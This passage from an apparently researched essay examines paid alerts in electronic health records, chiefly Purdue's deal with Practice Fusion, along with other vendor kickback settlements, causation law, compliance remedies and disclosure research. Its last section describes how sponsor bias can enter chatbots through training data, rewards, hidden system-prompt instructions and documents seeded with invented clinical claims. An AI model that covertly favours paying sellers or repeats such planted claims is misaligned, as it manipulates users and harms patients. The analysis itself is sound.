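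NextGen allegedly gave customers credits, often worth as much as $10,000, when their recommendation led to a sale. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor NextGen Healthcare Inc. to Pay $31 Million*, it also passed certification using an extra program designed only to perform the test. The allegations against athenahealth in the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Technology Vendor to Pay $18.25 Million* included free trips to the Kentucky Derby and the Masters golf tournament, payments of up to $3,000 for each new client that an existing customer referred, and payments to competitors for sending athenahealth their customers when they discontinued their own software. None of the allegations against athenahealth involved certification fraud.

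Modernizing Medicine (ModMed) is the closest parallel to Practice Fusion. It sold record software to dermatologists and other specialists, who often send tissue samples to pathology laboratories. The Department of Justice alleged in *Modernizing Medicine Agrees to Pay $45 Million to Resolve Allegations* that one laboratory, Miraca Life Sciences, paid ModMed to recommend it to doctors and arrange for them to use it. The whistleblower's lawyers, Phillips & Cohen, said in *EHR provider Modernizing Medicine pays $45M to settle DOJ, whistleblower case* (2022) that Miraca paid when ModMed's users sent it orders, and that ModMed gave Miraca exclusive "enhanced" interfaces inside the software.

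ModMed's deal differed from Purdue's in two ways. Purdue paid a fixed price, so after signing, Practice Fusion stood to gain from higher opioid sales only if those sales led to more business for it. A vendor that earns money on every order has a reason to keep steering doctors for as long as the deal lasts. ModMed also didn't need to give medical advice, because busy doctors tend to use the laboratory that takes fewer clicks to order from. The harm to patients is less obvious than with opioids, because a competent laboratory would have examined the sample either way. But competing laboratories lost business, and doctors may have ordered more tests because ordering was easy.

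In two other cases, the alleged kickback was the record software itself. Miraca, by then called Inform Diagnostics, had already settled claims that it subsidised doctors' record systems in return for referrals. Federal rules had allowed laboratories to donate such systems since 2006 under certain conditions, which Miraca allegedly broke, according to the Department of Justice's *Pathology Laboratory Agrees to Pay $63.5 Million for Providing Illegal Inducements* (2019). In 2025, a hospital group in Fresno, California, and its technology affiliate settled similar claims. The Department of Justice's *Fresno-Based Community Health System Agree to Pay $31.5 Million* also describes a private lounge where the affiliate served referring doctors expensive wine, liquor and cigars.

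| Case | Who allegedly paid whom | For what | How it came to light | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eClinicalWorks, 2017 | Vendor paid customers | Promoting its software | Whistleblower who had worked for a New York City agency | $155 million, including certification claims |
| Greenway, 2019 | Vendor paid customers | Recommending its software | Government lawsuit | $57.25 million, including certification claims |
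| Miraca, 2019 | Laboratory subsidised doctors' record systems | Laboratory referrals | Three whistleblower lawsuits | $63.5 million |
| Practice Fusion, 2020 | Drug companies paid vendor | Alerts that would increase sales | Government inquiry into certification | $145 million, including certification claims and a criminal fine |
| athenahealth, 2021 | Vendor paid customers, prospects and competitors | New software customers | Two whistleblower lawsuits | $18.25 million |
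| ModMed, 2022 | Miraca paid vendor | Steering laboratory orders | Whistleblower, a former ModMed vice president | $45 million, including certification claims |
| ModMed, 2022 | Vendor paid customers and industry figures | Recommending its software | Same lawsuit | Same settlement |
| NextGen, 2023 | Vendor gave customers credits and tickets | Recommending or buying its software | Two whistleblowers at a facility that used it | $31 million, including certification claims |
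| Community Health System, 2025 | Hospital group and affiliate gave doctors subsidies and perks | Patient referrals | Whistleblower | $31.5 million |

Apart from Practice Fusion's criminal case, these are civil settlements of allegations, and no court found anyone liable. Phillips & Cohen also lists smaller settlements with CareCloud ($3.8 million) and Konica Minolta ($500,000).

Only Practice Fusion and ModMed are alleged to have taken money to influence doctors' orders, but that doesn't mean the practice is rare. The U.S. Attorney's Office in Vermont, one of the smallest in the country, handled five of the six large vendor cases, so the list may reflect where one group of prosecutors was looking. Payments for steering are also harder to discover than payments to customers. Every customer who received a $10,000 credit from NextGen knew about it, but a dermatologist who found Miraca's interface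 convenient had no reason to suspect a payment. The person who reported ModMed had been its vice president of product management, and few people at a software company would know both how a feature works and who paid for it.

### The subpoenas to GSK, AstraZeneca and Merck

After 2020, the obvious next step for prosecutors was to pursue the other drug companies that had paid for alerts. At least three drug companies told shareholders that the Department of Justice had subpoenaed them over electronic medical records: Merck in 2019, AstraZeneca in 2020 and GSK in 2023. By January 2024 the department had announced no resolution with any of them, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ's Healthcare Probes of AI Tools Rooted in Purdue Pharma Case* (2024). It is unclear what has become of the inquiries since. A subpoena is a demand for information, and a company that receives one may have done nothing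 wrong.

Bloomberg Law presented the subpoenas as part of a wider inquiry into artificial intelligence in patient records. Its sources said prosecutors were asking general questions about generative tools and might still be working out a strategy. But Merck and AstraZeneca received their subpoenas before generative tools were in common use, so those subpoenas more likely concerned ordinary alerts like Purdue's. Manny Abascal, a lawyer who had represented one of the vendors that settled in Vermont, expected false-claims investigations of AI to become "a 2027, 2028 problem".

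In July 2025, the Department of Justice's *DOJ-HHS False Claims Act Working Group* listed the manipulation of health-record systems "to drive inappropriate utilization" among the government's enforcement priorities.

### How much of the motive has to be sales

A drug company that pays for an alert may want both healthier patients and higher sales, and courts have had to decide whether paying with such mixed motives is a crime.

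The leading case is *United States v. Greber*, decided in 1985 by the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit. Alvin Greber, a doctor, ran a company that supplied portable heart monitors. When another doctor ordered a monitor for a Medicare patient, the company billed Medicare and passed on part of the money as an "interpretation fee". Greber argued that the doctors had earned their fees by doing real work, but the court upheld his conviction. It held that a payment is illegal if even one of its purposes is to induce referrals, and other appeals courts have since adopted this "one purpose" test.

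Under this test, Practice Fusion could not have defended itself by showing that it had done real programming work for Purdue's money. Florence also warned drug companies that a deal can be unlawful even if it promotes a drug only for the uses on its label. Florence advised them to ask, among other things, whether a vendor deal's measure of success included a return on investment and whether a commercial department was paying, both of which were true at Purdue.

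The test could arguably criminalize people who do good. A vaccine maker that pays for an accurate reminder presumably hopes to sell vaccine, and Medicare pays for many vaccinations, so on a literal reading "one purpose" of the payment is illegal. Prosecutors must also show that the people involved acted knowingly and willfully. They are unlikely to spend years on a reminder that follows the official vaccination schedule, but an honest sponsor still has to rely on their judgment.

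A more lenient test would also have drawbacks. If sales had to be the main purpose, companies could attach a research study to every deal and argue that the research mattered more. Practice Fusion and Purdue had such a study ready. Prosecutors might still have won that case because of the emails, but they would have had a much harder time against companies whose staff wrote less down.

### Whether the kickback has to change the prescription

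Prosecutors do not have to show that any doctor prescribed differently to prove a kickback crime. A suit to recover money under the False Claims Act may require such proof, because the 2010 amendment to the Anti-Kickback Statute covers only claims "resulting from" a kickback, and appeals courts disagree about what that phrase means.

In 2018 the Third Circuit required only a "link" between the kickback and the claim. The law firm Sidley summarised this test as requiring that the patient was "exposed to" the illegal recommendation and that somebody submitted a claim for that patient. The Eighth and Sixth Circuits later required "but-for" causation, meaning the claim would not have existed without the kickback. In October 2023 the Supreme Court declined to review the Sixth Circuit's decision, according to Foley & Lardner's *Anti-Kickback Statute Premised False Claims Cases*.

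The First Circuit, which covers most of New England, joined them in *United States v. Regeneron* in February 2025. The government alleged that Regeneron, a drug company, had used donations to a charity to cover patients' share of the cost of its eye drug. Judge Kayatta (2025), who wrote the opinion, framed the appeal as a question about the meaning of "resulting from". The court rejected the government's argument that an improper inducement followed by a claim was enough (Skadden, 2025). The government must show that the kickback "actually caused a physician to provide different medical treatment" (quoted in Mondaq, *First Circuit Adopts Defense-Friendly But-For Causation Standard for AKS-Predicated FCA Claims*).

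The First Circuit's decision made the split three circuits to one in favor of requiring but-for causation, according to Morgan Lewis' *First Circuit Holds 'But For' Causation Required to Demonstrate Falsity* (2025). The Seventh Circuit had declined to take a side in 2024, although it said in passing that the law requires some "causal nexus" between the kickback and each claim. Vermont is in the Second Circuit, which is on neither side of the split.

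The difference between the two tests matters a great deal for paid alerts. The Practice Fusion doctors in Li and Zhou's sample made about 222,000 Medicare claims for long-acting opioids from 2016 to 2018. Under the link test, the government could have tried to recover money for each of these claims that followed an alert. Li and Zhou estimate that the alerts caused only about 13,000 of the 222,000 claims, or roughly one in seventeen. These figures cover all brands of long-acting opioid, so the numbers for Purdue's drugs alone would be smaller, but the ratio between the two tests might be similar.

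Nobody could identify the 13,000 prescriptions individually. An alert has the most influence when two options seem about equally good for the patient, because a small bias then decides between them. Each of those prescriptions looks reasonable in isolation, and the doctor may sincerely believe that the alert made no difference. The government would therefore have to offer a statistical estimate, and it's unclear whether a court that requires but-for causation would accept one in place of evidence about individual patients.

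The stricter test has a good argument in its favor. Medicare would have paid for most of the 222,000 prescriptions anyway, so making a company repay all of them, with damages that can triple the amount, would punish it for spending it did not cause. But under this test the law would deter a subtle bias less than an obvious one, even if the subtle bias affected more patients, because the government could prove very few claims against a sponsor that slightly nudged millions of decisions.

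Prosecutors and whistleblowers increasingly rely on false certification as another route to liability, according to Reuters' *False Claims Act Liability* (2025). Those who bill Medicare certify that they have obeyed the kickback law, so a false certification may make a claim false even if the kickback changed nothing. Akin's *Circuit Split Regarding But-For Causation in False Claims Act/Anti-Kickback Act Cases* (2025) considers whether this is a separate route or whether the 2010 amendment left only one. False certification may also fit paid alerts badly, because the pharmacist who bills for an opioid has taken no money from the drug company and does not know that the software company has.

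### What the law leaves uncovered

A recommender can be biased against its users even if no federal programme pays, no money changes hands, or nobody knowingly breaks the law. The Anti-Kickback Statute does not apply in any of these cases.

Private insurance is the simplest gap. Doctors saw Practice Fusion's pain alerts for patients with all kinds of insurance, so Medicare and Medicaid inevitably paid for some of the prescriptions. But record software usually knows who insures a patient, and a sponsor could ask for one more condition in the rule:

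```
IF the patient meets the clinical criteria
   AND the patient has private insurance
THEN show the sponsored alert
```

Prosecutors might still argue that the alert changed doctors' habits and so affected their Medicare patients too. Li and Zhou's finding that the effect continued after the pain alerts ended would support this argument. Some states have kickback laws that cover private insurance, and a 2018 federal law does the same for laboratories and addiction treatment. The federal law might apply to a deal like Miraca's, but it does not cover a drug company that pays for an alert.

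A company that promotes its own products may not need to pay anyone. Vohra Wound Physicians, which treats wounds in nursing homes, controlled the record software that its doctors used. Its doctors performed debridement, the removal of dead tissue, for which Medicare pays more when it is surgical. Vohra allegedly programmed the software to bill for surgical debridement whichever kind the doctor had performed, and to create false records to match, according to the Department of Justice's *Vohra Wound Physicians and its Owner Agree to Pay $45M*. The software also allegedly restricted doctors' clinical decisions. The government sued without a whistleblower (Arnold & Porter, *DOJ and HHS Cracking Down on Alleged Wound Care Fraud*, 2026), and Vohra settled in November 2025.

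Prosecutors did not need to prove a kickback in that case because the bills themselves were allegedly false. Suppose instead that a hospital group's software lists the group's own scanning centre first, but the scan is medically reasonable and the bill is accurate. The doctor has still seen a biased list. Even without a false bill, other laws might apply, such as the Stark Law, which restricts certain referrals between doctors and businesses with which they have financial ties. That would depend on how the group paid its doctors, and the order of the list might not matter.

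Kickback law is hardest to apply to bias that nobody intended. Practice Fusion's emails made willfulness fairly easy to prove, but Nathaniel Mendell, a former acting U.S. attorney in Boston, doubted that investigators would find such evidence about a system that learns. "Where would you find the fingerprints?" he asked Bloomberg Law. Such a system could use doctors' responses to its alerts to adjust the wording by itself.

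This problem is smaller if somebody deliberately set the system to increase a sponsor's sales, because choosing that goal is evidence of intent. It is larger if the staff only wanted doctors to accept more alerts, and the system learned that doctors accepted alerts favouring a sponsor's drug more often. A civil lawsuit would not necessarily avoid the problem, since a plaintiff who argues that a claim was false because of a kickback must still prove the kickback, including willfulness. In *Hart v. McKesson* (2024), the Second Circuit held that a company acts willfully only if it knows that its conduct is in some way unlawful. A vendor that never examined what its software had learned could truthfully say that it lacked this knowledge.

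## Remedies: outside review, separation from sales, and disclosure

Practice Fusion's agreement with prosecutors imposed a penalty and set detailed rules for how a vendor may build an alert that a drug company pays for. No federal law provided such rules. They applied only to Practice Fusion and expired in 2023.

### The money

Under its agreement with the Department of Justice, Practice Fusion paid a criminal fine of $25,398,300, forfeited $959,700 and paid $118,642,000 to settle the civil claims. These sums add up to exactly $145 million, so the two sides probably agreed on the total before dividing it.

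The forfeiture equaled the price of Purdue's contract. By itself it would deter nobody, since a company that got caught would roughly break even. The fine and forfeiture together came to about 27 times the price, so a vendor that cared only about money would turn down a similar deal if it saw more than about a 4 percent chance of paying such a penalty. Even that penalty may be too small, because prosecutors found the pain alerts while investigating something else, and a vendor might well have put its chance of being caught below 4 percent.

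Much of the cost also fell on people who had not made the deal. Allscripts bought Practice Fusion almost two years after the Purdue contract took effect, so its shareholders bore the cost unless Allscripts could recover the money from the sellers. However, Allscripts did own the company during the last year of the alerts.

On April 28, 2026, a federal court in New Jersey ordered Purdue to pay a $3.544 billion fine and forfeit another $2 billion. These penalties cover all of Purdue's crimes, with no separate amount for the alerts. The U.S. Department of Justice will credit up to $1.775 billion against the forfeiture if Purdue leaves bankruptcy as a company run for the public benefit, with its proceeds going to state and local programmes against addiction. The department expects to collect the remaining $225 million, about 4 percent of the combined fine and forfeiture, according to KTVU's *$5.5B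 judgment against Purdue Pharma paves way for opioid deal* (2026).

Collecting more would have taken money from Purdue's other creditors, mainly state and local governments. So the arrangement is a reasonable way to divide what a bankrupt company has left, but the $5.5 billion figure greatly overstates what Purdue will pay for its crimes.

Prosecutors charged only companies with the kickback. They charged one employee, Steven Mack, for deleting files. The agreement left them free to charge other employees and required Practice Fusion to help. New charges are now unlikely, since the usual time limit for federal crimes is five years and the alerts ended in the spring of 2019.

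### The outside reviewer

The agreement required Practice Fusion to hire an outside reviewer, called an oversight organization, and to get its approval before launching a sponsored alert. In 2016 the company's own chief medical officer had given the medical approval.

The Justice Department's *Oversight Organization Mandate Addendum* (2020) was meant to make the reviewer independent. Practice Fusion proposed two candidates and stated which it preferred. Prosecutors could accept that choice, take the other candidate or ask for more names. Nobody with past or present ties to the company was eligible. Practice Fusion also had to promise not to employ the reviewer for at least two years after the job ended, so the reviewer would have less reason to be lenient in the hope of later work. For each alert, the reviewer had to use medical experts in the relevant field who had no financial connection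 to the sponsor.

Practice Fusion paid the reviewer's fees, which created a small new conflict of interest. As a safeguard, prosecutors had the final say in disputes over bills and access to documents. They also had the final say if Practice Fusion challenged the reviewer's verdict on an alert, so lawyers could have ended up deciding a medical question.

The reviewer had to judge whether each alert was medically appropriate and "commercially neutral". The compliance rules, which Allscripts (2020) filed with securities regulators, explain the second term as "not influenced or directed by its sponsors' commercial interests". This tests how an alert came about, so a vaccine reminder that follows the official schedule can pass even if it sells a lot of vaccine. If a marketer chose an alert's threshold, the alert can fail even though it is medically sound.

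A reviewer could apply the test by asking whether the alert would look the same if a sponsor with nothing to sell had paid for it. A charity for people with chronic pain would presumably have had no reason to ask for a box that recorded "Extended Release Opioid initiated". The test works less well for the choice of topic. Without a sponsor, the vendor might not have built an alert about pain, but a reviewer who rejected alerts for that reason would have to reject nearly all sponsored alerts.

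By August 2021, the reviewer had resigned and prosecutors had notified Practice Fusion that it might be in breach of the agreement. They alleged that it had failed to hire a replacement, had not given the reviewer adequate access to information and witnesses, and had not paid some of the reviewer's expenses, according to *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Vermont). That autumn, Practice Fusion denied any breach and said it had fixed any that might have occurred. The two sides settled in March 2022. Practice Fusion paid $200,000 and accepted eleven more weeks under the agreement, without admitting anything. The agreement allowed penalties of up to $25,000 a day, so the payment equaled eight days at the maximum rate.

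If the allegations are true, they show how easily a company can weaken this kind of review. The pain alerts looked innocent on the screen, so a reviewer checking for commercial influence would have to read emails and interview staff, and the company controls access to both. The company can also make the work unpleasant by arguing over bills, even when someone else makes the final decision about them.

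The public learned very little from the review because the reviewer had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and could send its findings only to the company and the government. It is therefore unclear whether the reviewer ever judged a sponsored alert. There may have been none to judge, since Practice Fusion had removed its existing ones in 2019 and paused sales of new ones.

Under Practice Fusion's settlement with the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Vermont, both sides' obligations ended on April 13, 2023. Prosecutors then had 30 days to seek dismissal of the charges if the company had complied. The office publicised the 2022 dispute but apparently not the end of the case. No other supervision was in place to take over, because the health department's inspector general had decided not to impose a corporate integrity agreement, a long-term compliance deal that often accompanies health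 care fraud settlements.

### Keeping sales out of the design

The reviewer saw an alert only after Practice Fusion had proposed it. Other rules in the compliance addendum were meant to keep the sponsor's commercial staff away from the alert from the start, and most of them correspond to a problem with the pain alerts.

| What the rules required | What had happened with the pain alerts |
|---|---|
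| Sponsors stay out of the design, wording, triggers and choice of guideline | Purdue's marketers asked for extended-release opioids and chose the questionnaire |
| No money from a sponsor's sales, marketing or brand budgets | Three brands' marketing budgets split the cost |
| No sales or marketing staff from the sponsor at meetings | Marketers for all three brands attended the pitch in September 2015 |
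| No selling on the expected return, or on higher sales of a drug or "class of drugs" | Practice Fusion forecast a return of 5.8 to 7.8 times the cost |
| The chief clinical officer records why the alert omits any part of a guideline | The alerts omitted dose limits and the advice to start with a short-acting opioid |
| Yearly checks against current guidelines | The alerts departed from the CDC guideline for almost three years |

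The words "class of drugs" matter most, because the contract with Purdue had ruled out promoting only Purdue's own products. The new rules would also have barred Practice Fusion from selling an alert on the basis that it would increase sales of the whole class.

The rule about budgets is easier to get around. A drug company can pay for an alert from its medical department's budget and increase that budget to cover the cost. Practice Fusion had to get a written promise that the money did not come from marketing, and to take "reasonable measures" to ask about its source. But Purdue's original contract had contained a promise to follow national guidelines, and neither company kept it.

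A vendor may favor a sponsor's product without being told to. If Practice Fusion's doctors had designed a pain alert without ever speaking to Purdue, they would still have known that their employer needed buyers and that Purdue was unlikely to buy an alert advising lower opioid doses. The sponsor could also still review the finished alert for consistency with its drug's label. This is a sensible safety check, since the drug's maker knows its label well, but a sponsor that can decline to fund an alert after reading it has some influence over the next draft.

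Separating clinical from commercial staff inside the vendor is at least as important as keeping the sponsor's marketers out. The agreement credited Practice Fusion with reorganising to put more distance between its clinical and commercial work, and with putting qualified people in charge of the clinical part. How well this works depends on who sets the clinicians' pay and whether it rises with revenue from alerts. The compliance rules did not cover either point. They banned sponsor payments that depended on an alert's success, but not commissions for the vendor's own sales staff, such as the one the director of national accounts had earned on the Purdue deal.

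Practice Fusion's compliance staff also had to monitor employees who worked on sponsored alerts, partly by checking their written messages at random. Such checks might have caught the April 2015 emails about leaving the forecast out of the proposal. But employees who know about the checks can talk by phone instead, and Practice Fusion's staff had already planned to present the forecast aloud.

One rule could have discouraged useful research. Practice Fusion had to notify prosecutors and the reviewer if any employee prepared a report on how an alert affected the sponsor's sales, including any forecast that compared a test group with a control group. The sales forecast had been central to the crime, so such a report is a good warning sign. But a randomised trial testing whether an alert was putting more patients on opioids would produce almost the same numbers. The rule required only notice,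 so Practice Fusion could still have run such a trial, though cautious staff might have preferred not to. A better rule would have required the company to send the results to the reviewer and keep them from the sales team.

The rules also applied only to alerts in Practice Fusion's software and to alerts that its former employees worked on elsewhere in the corporate group. Other staff at Allscripts could have built a sponsored alert for another Allscripts product without following any of them. Practice Fusion did have to tell prosecutors about any evidence of kickbacks at rival vendors, except for what it learned while negotiating a merger or similar deal. That exception is understandable, but a company examining another's books before a purchase is unusually well placed to find a kickback.

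### Code versions and the bug list

Practice Fusion also agreed to have its data export feature tested again, keep old versions of its code and post a list of known bugs for its customers (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Vermont, *Additional Compliance Terms*, 2020). Failing to comply could cost the company $15,000 a day.

These duties mainly addressed the allegations about certification, such as the claim that Practice Fusion disabled the export feature after the test. If the company keeps the version that passed, an investigator can compare it with the version customers use.

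The duty to keep code would have been less useful against the pain alerts. It covered only versions that Practice Fusion had used or relied on for government testing, certification or surveillance. If a vendor added an alert after one test and removed it before the next, the duty would not clearly require it to keep any version containing the alert. An alert's rules and menu may also be stored in a database separate from the program's code. An investigator would need dated copies of every rule, message and menu to reconstruct what doctors saw on a given day, and a record of who approved each change.

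The bug list had to describe each bug and give the date when Practice Fusion first learned of it. The company also had to review its bug reports and customer complaints twice a year. Customers could see the list on the company's portal, so a doctor could check whether a problem such as a missing lab result was a known fault. The pain alerts would not have belonged on the list, because they worked as their designers intended. The agreement's examples of patient safety problems were also malfunctions, such as displaying the wrong drug or mixing up two patients' records.

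### What doctors could look up

None of the compliance rules required Practice Fusion to tell doctors that a company had paid for an alert. Federal certification rules already came close to that by letting users look up an alert's developer and funder. In 2016 the entry also had to give the alert's medical source and the date of its release or revision. An accurate entry for the pain alerts might have looked like this:

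```
Source:     Clinical Quality Measure 131
Developer:  Practice Fusion
Funding:    Purdue Pharma
Released:   July 6, 2016
```

Purdue's contract called the company "the funding source" for the programme, the same term the certification rule used, so whoever drafted the contract may have had the rule in mind. A doctor who found this entry would have learned Purdue's name, which is an important fact. But the first line might have reassured the doctor more than the third line worried them, because a federal quality measure sounds respectable and the entry would not show how far the alert departed from it. The doctor would also have had to look for the entry, since the rule did not require a label on the alert itself.

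ONC (2024) revised these requirements in its HTI-1 rule. From January 2025, vendors of certified software had to provide 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supplied, according to Nonalgorithmic. These included who paid for the tool, its training data, its known risks and how well it performed. Vendors also had to manage the tools' risks. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes that the duty applied only to tools supplied as part of the certified software. Healthcare Dive reported that the information would go to "a limited set of identified users", so a hospital's software team might see it while a doctor using the tool did not.

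This was far more than doctors could look up in 2016, but it described the tool, not the deal behind it. A vendor could have truthfully filled in all 31 items about a paid tool without mentioning that the sponsor's marketers had set a sales target.

In December 2025, ONC proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and dropping the whole list for predictive tools, which it called AI "model cards" (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). It cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI (Reed Smith, *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*). The final rule, HTI-5, issued in October 2026, removed only 14 criteria (Vaidya 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*), but it still eliminated the model cards (Pennic 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule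 to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

The final rule takes effect 60 days after its publication on October 28, and some parts follow on January 1, 2027, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). In early December 2026, the old requirements still formally apply for a few more weeks. The list of 31 items would not have covered the pain alerts, because they followed fixed rules. The relevant provision for such alerts is the older one about funding. Anyone who relies on it will need to check the amended regulation, because public discussion has concentrated on AI.

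ONC has a reasonable point about clinical utility. A doctor with fifteen minutes for a patient is unlikely to study 31 facts about a risk score, and vendors have to pay people to compile them. But a funder's name can be useful to people other than doctors, such as researchers. Li and Zhou learned where to look from the prosecution. A public register of sponsored alerts, listing each one's sponsor and launch date, would have given researchers the same information in 2016. These rules instead put the information inside each product, so a researcher would have had to collect it vendor by vendor.

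### Whether disclosure makes advice better

The best-known evidence against relying on disclosure is an experiment in Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants guessed the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers, who could examine the jar more closely, suggested values to them. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. Some of those paid for high guesses knew that the guesser would learn about this incentive.

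Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when the conflict was secret and about $24 when it was disclosed. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by only about $3 more than those who didn't, which did not make up for the extra $4 of exaggeration, and they earned less.

Cain and colleagues offered two explanations for why disclosure may lead advisers to exaggerate. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may exaggerate to compensate. The adviser may also feel entitled to exaggerate because the listener has been warned.

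Later experiments suggest that the result depends on the setting. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) found that disclosure neither hurt nor helped. Church and Kuang (2009) found that it reduced bias when recipients of advice could pay to punish a dishonest adviser. Sah (2019) found that it could also help when advisers worked under a professional norm of putting clients first. But Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people sometimes trusted an adviser less after a disclosure yet felt more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing would look like an accusation.

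Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised trial in real medical care in which patients received letters about their doctors' financial ties to industry. The letters increased patients' knowledge but had no measurable effect on their trust in the doctor. The patients may have judged the ties harmless, or may not have known what to do with the information.

These results apply only partly to paid alerts. The pressure to comply should be weaker, because a doctor can close an alert without offending anybody. The feeling of entitlement could be at least as strong, because the marketers who shape an alert never meet the patients and could tell themselves that doctors know who paid. A doctor who distrusts an alert would also find it difficult to punish the vendor, because switching to another vendor's software is hard.

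Biased advice is also harder to discount here than it was with the coins. The guessers knew that a conflicted adviser wanted a high number, so they could subtract something. A doctor who learned that Purdue had paid for the pain alerts could guess that the menu might favour opioids and be warier of the opioid option. But much of the bias was in what the alert left out, such as the advice to start with a short-acting drug. A doctor who did not already know that advice could not have worked it out from knowing that Purdue had paid.

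Disclosure may do more good when it can still affect whether an adviser takes the money. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Those who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to decline it, so that they could disclose that they had none. A drug company might react the same way. Purdue's own physician had already asked how the programme would look. If the rules had required a line above the menu stating that the maker of OxyContin had paid for it, Purdue might not have bought the alert.

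## How payment can enter a learned recommender or a chatbot

Purdue's marketers had to ask for extended-release opioids to be included in the draft of the pain alert, and their emails survived. A system that learns from data can come to favour a sponsor's product without such a request, and sometimes without anyone intending it.

### A small weight on payment

Suppose a recommender gives every option a score and shows the user whichever option scores highest:

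```
score(x, a) = v(x, a) + w × b(a)

v(x, a)   how good option a is for user x
b(a)      what the seller of option a pays
w         how much weight the payment gets
```

A recommender that ignores payment gives it a weight of w = 0. Suppose option A is worth 0.70 to a user and option B is worth 0.66, and that A's seller pays nothing while B's seller pays 0.5. A scores 0.70 at any weight. B scores 0.66 + 0.5w, which is more than 0.70 once w exceeds 0.08. The recommendation switches abruptly at that point, so this user always sees A at a weight of 0.07 and always sees B at 0.09.

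A small weight on payment changes the recommendation only when two options are almost equally good for the user. At w = 0.1, the payment adds 0.05 to B's score, so a user for whom A is better by 0.20 still sees A.

We can illustrate the effect on sales with a large hypothetical group of users who all buy what the recommender shows them. The difference in how good A and B are for each user is spread evenly across the group, from 0.5 in favor of A to 0.5 in favor of B.

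| Weight (w) | Added to B's score | Users who see B | Average loss per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 55% | 0.00125 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 60% | 0.005 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 70% | 0.02 |

At w = 0.1, B's sales rise by 10%, and the average user loses about 0.00125 on a scale from 0 to 1. One user in twenty gets a different recommendation, and those users lose 0.025 each on average. Doubling the weight doubles both the number of users who switch and their average loss, so the extra sales grow in proportion to the weight while the total harm grows with its square. At small weights, the extra sales therefore do users very little harm, and a company that monitors only average quality will probably not notice it.

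This reasoning assumes that v is accurate, but a real recommender has only an estimate of what is good for the user. If the estimate leaves out a risk, a bad option can seem almost as good as the best one. This could happen with long-acting opioids in the pain alert's menu, and a patient who had never taken an opioid could then lose far more than the table shows.

### Where the weight can enter

The weight w describes how a system behaves and need not appear as a number in the code. A learned system can behave as if w were above zero because of its training data, its labels, its reward, the documents it retrieves, its operator's instructions, or the way its owner chooses between versions.

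A language model learns from a huge collection of text, and somebody decides what goes into it. If a company adds articles that drug makers paid for, the model will tend to repeat the claims in those articles. The pain alert did not learn from data, but its designers also worked from a set of sources. Purdue influenced that set when it asked for the alert to include the treatments listed in a journal article, plus opioids.

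Many recommenders learn from labels, often records of what people bought or clicked. Suppose a company trained a system to predict what Practice Fusion's doctors would prescribe. Its training records from 2016 to 2018 would include the extra long-acting opioid prescriptions that Li and Zhou attributed to the alerts. The system would learn to suggest slightly too many of these drugs, even if Purdue had stopped paying years earlier. The pain alert could not acquire a bias from past prescriptions in this way, because it followed fixed rules.

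In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a scoring program rewards each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A company could count purchases as part of the reward, much as Practice Fusion defined success for the pain alert as more prescriptions for Purdue's drugs. The research framework *NaiAD* (2026) openly optimises both usefulness to the user and commercial value. The paper calls for clear labels on all sponsored content and warns that models trained to blend advertising smoothly into their answers could be used to manipulate people.

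Commercial influence can also enter a reward indirectly. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) notes that companies keep refining language models on user feedback, so sponsored text that users respond well to could shape later versions. It calls for practical ways to remove sponsored content from a trained model, a problem Practice Fusion did not face in 2019 because it could delete its alerts.

Many chatbots search for documents and read them before answering. A seller can influence the answer by paying for the documents, without paying the chatbot's owner. In that case w is still zero, but the documents inflate the system's estimate of v. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that language models tended to recommend well-known brands, but that a rival using authoritative-sounding text, such as invented claims of clinical evidence, reliably beat the leading brand in head-to-head comparisons. When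 every brand used such text, the advantage nearly vanished and the models again recommended the famous brand. But a brand that didn't use it while its competitors did got no recommendations, so each seller had a reason to keep using it.

The pain alert retrieved no documents. The closest thing it had to retrieval was the Brief Pain Inventory, which added information to the patient's record that could then bring up the treatment menu.

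The company that offers a chatbot usually gives it standing instructions, called a system prompt, which users normally do not see. The company can add a sentence telling the model to favour certain sellers and delete it the next day. Such an instruction is the closest parallel to the requests that Purdue's marketers made for the pain alert. It is also probably the easiest form of bias to prove, if someone has kept the old prompts.

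Finally, a company can introduce a bias by choosing which versions to keep. Suppose a team tests small changes to a chatbot's wording and keeps those that raise revenue. If 20 of these changes each move half a percent of users from option A to option B, the combined effect is the same as setting w to 0.2 in the table above. Each engineer could truthfully deny having added a payment to the system. The pain alert had a similar measure, "Rx lift", or extra prescriptions. But the court papers do not describe any test comparing finished versions, so the measure could only have influenced the design through the people who knew about it.

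### Bias that nobody paid for

Language models can favour a company's products even when nobody has paid for this or planned it. Wanjek (2026), in *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots*, describes a study in *Nature Health* by Daiju Ueda of Osaka Metropolitan University and colleagues. Five leading models overwhelmingly favoured some drug products over others with the same active ingredient, and their choices were associated with how well known and visible online the products were. The choices often differed from what doctors prescribe, and in a simulation they substantially raised spending on medicines.

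One likely explanation is that famous brands appear more in the training text, often because their makers spent heavily on marketing. In that case, money influenced the recommendation, but not through a deal with the company that built the model, so the model does not have a paid objective.

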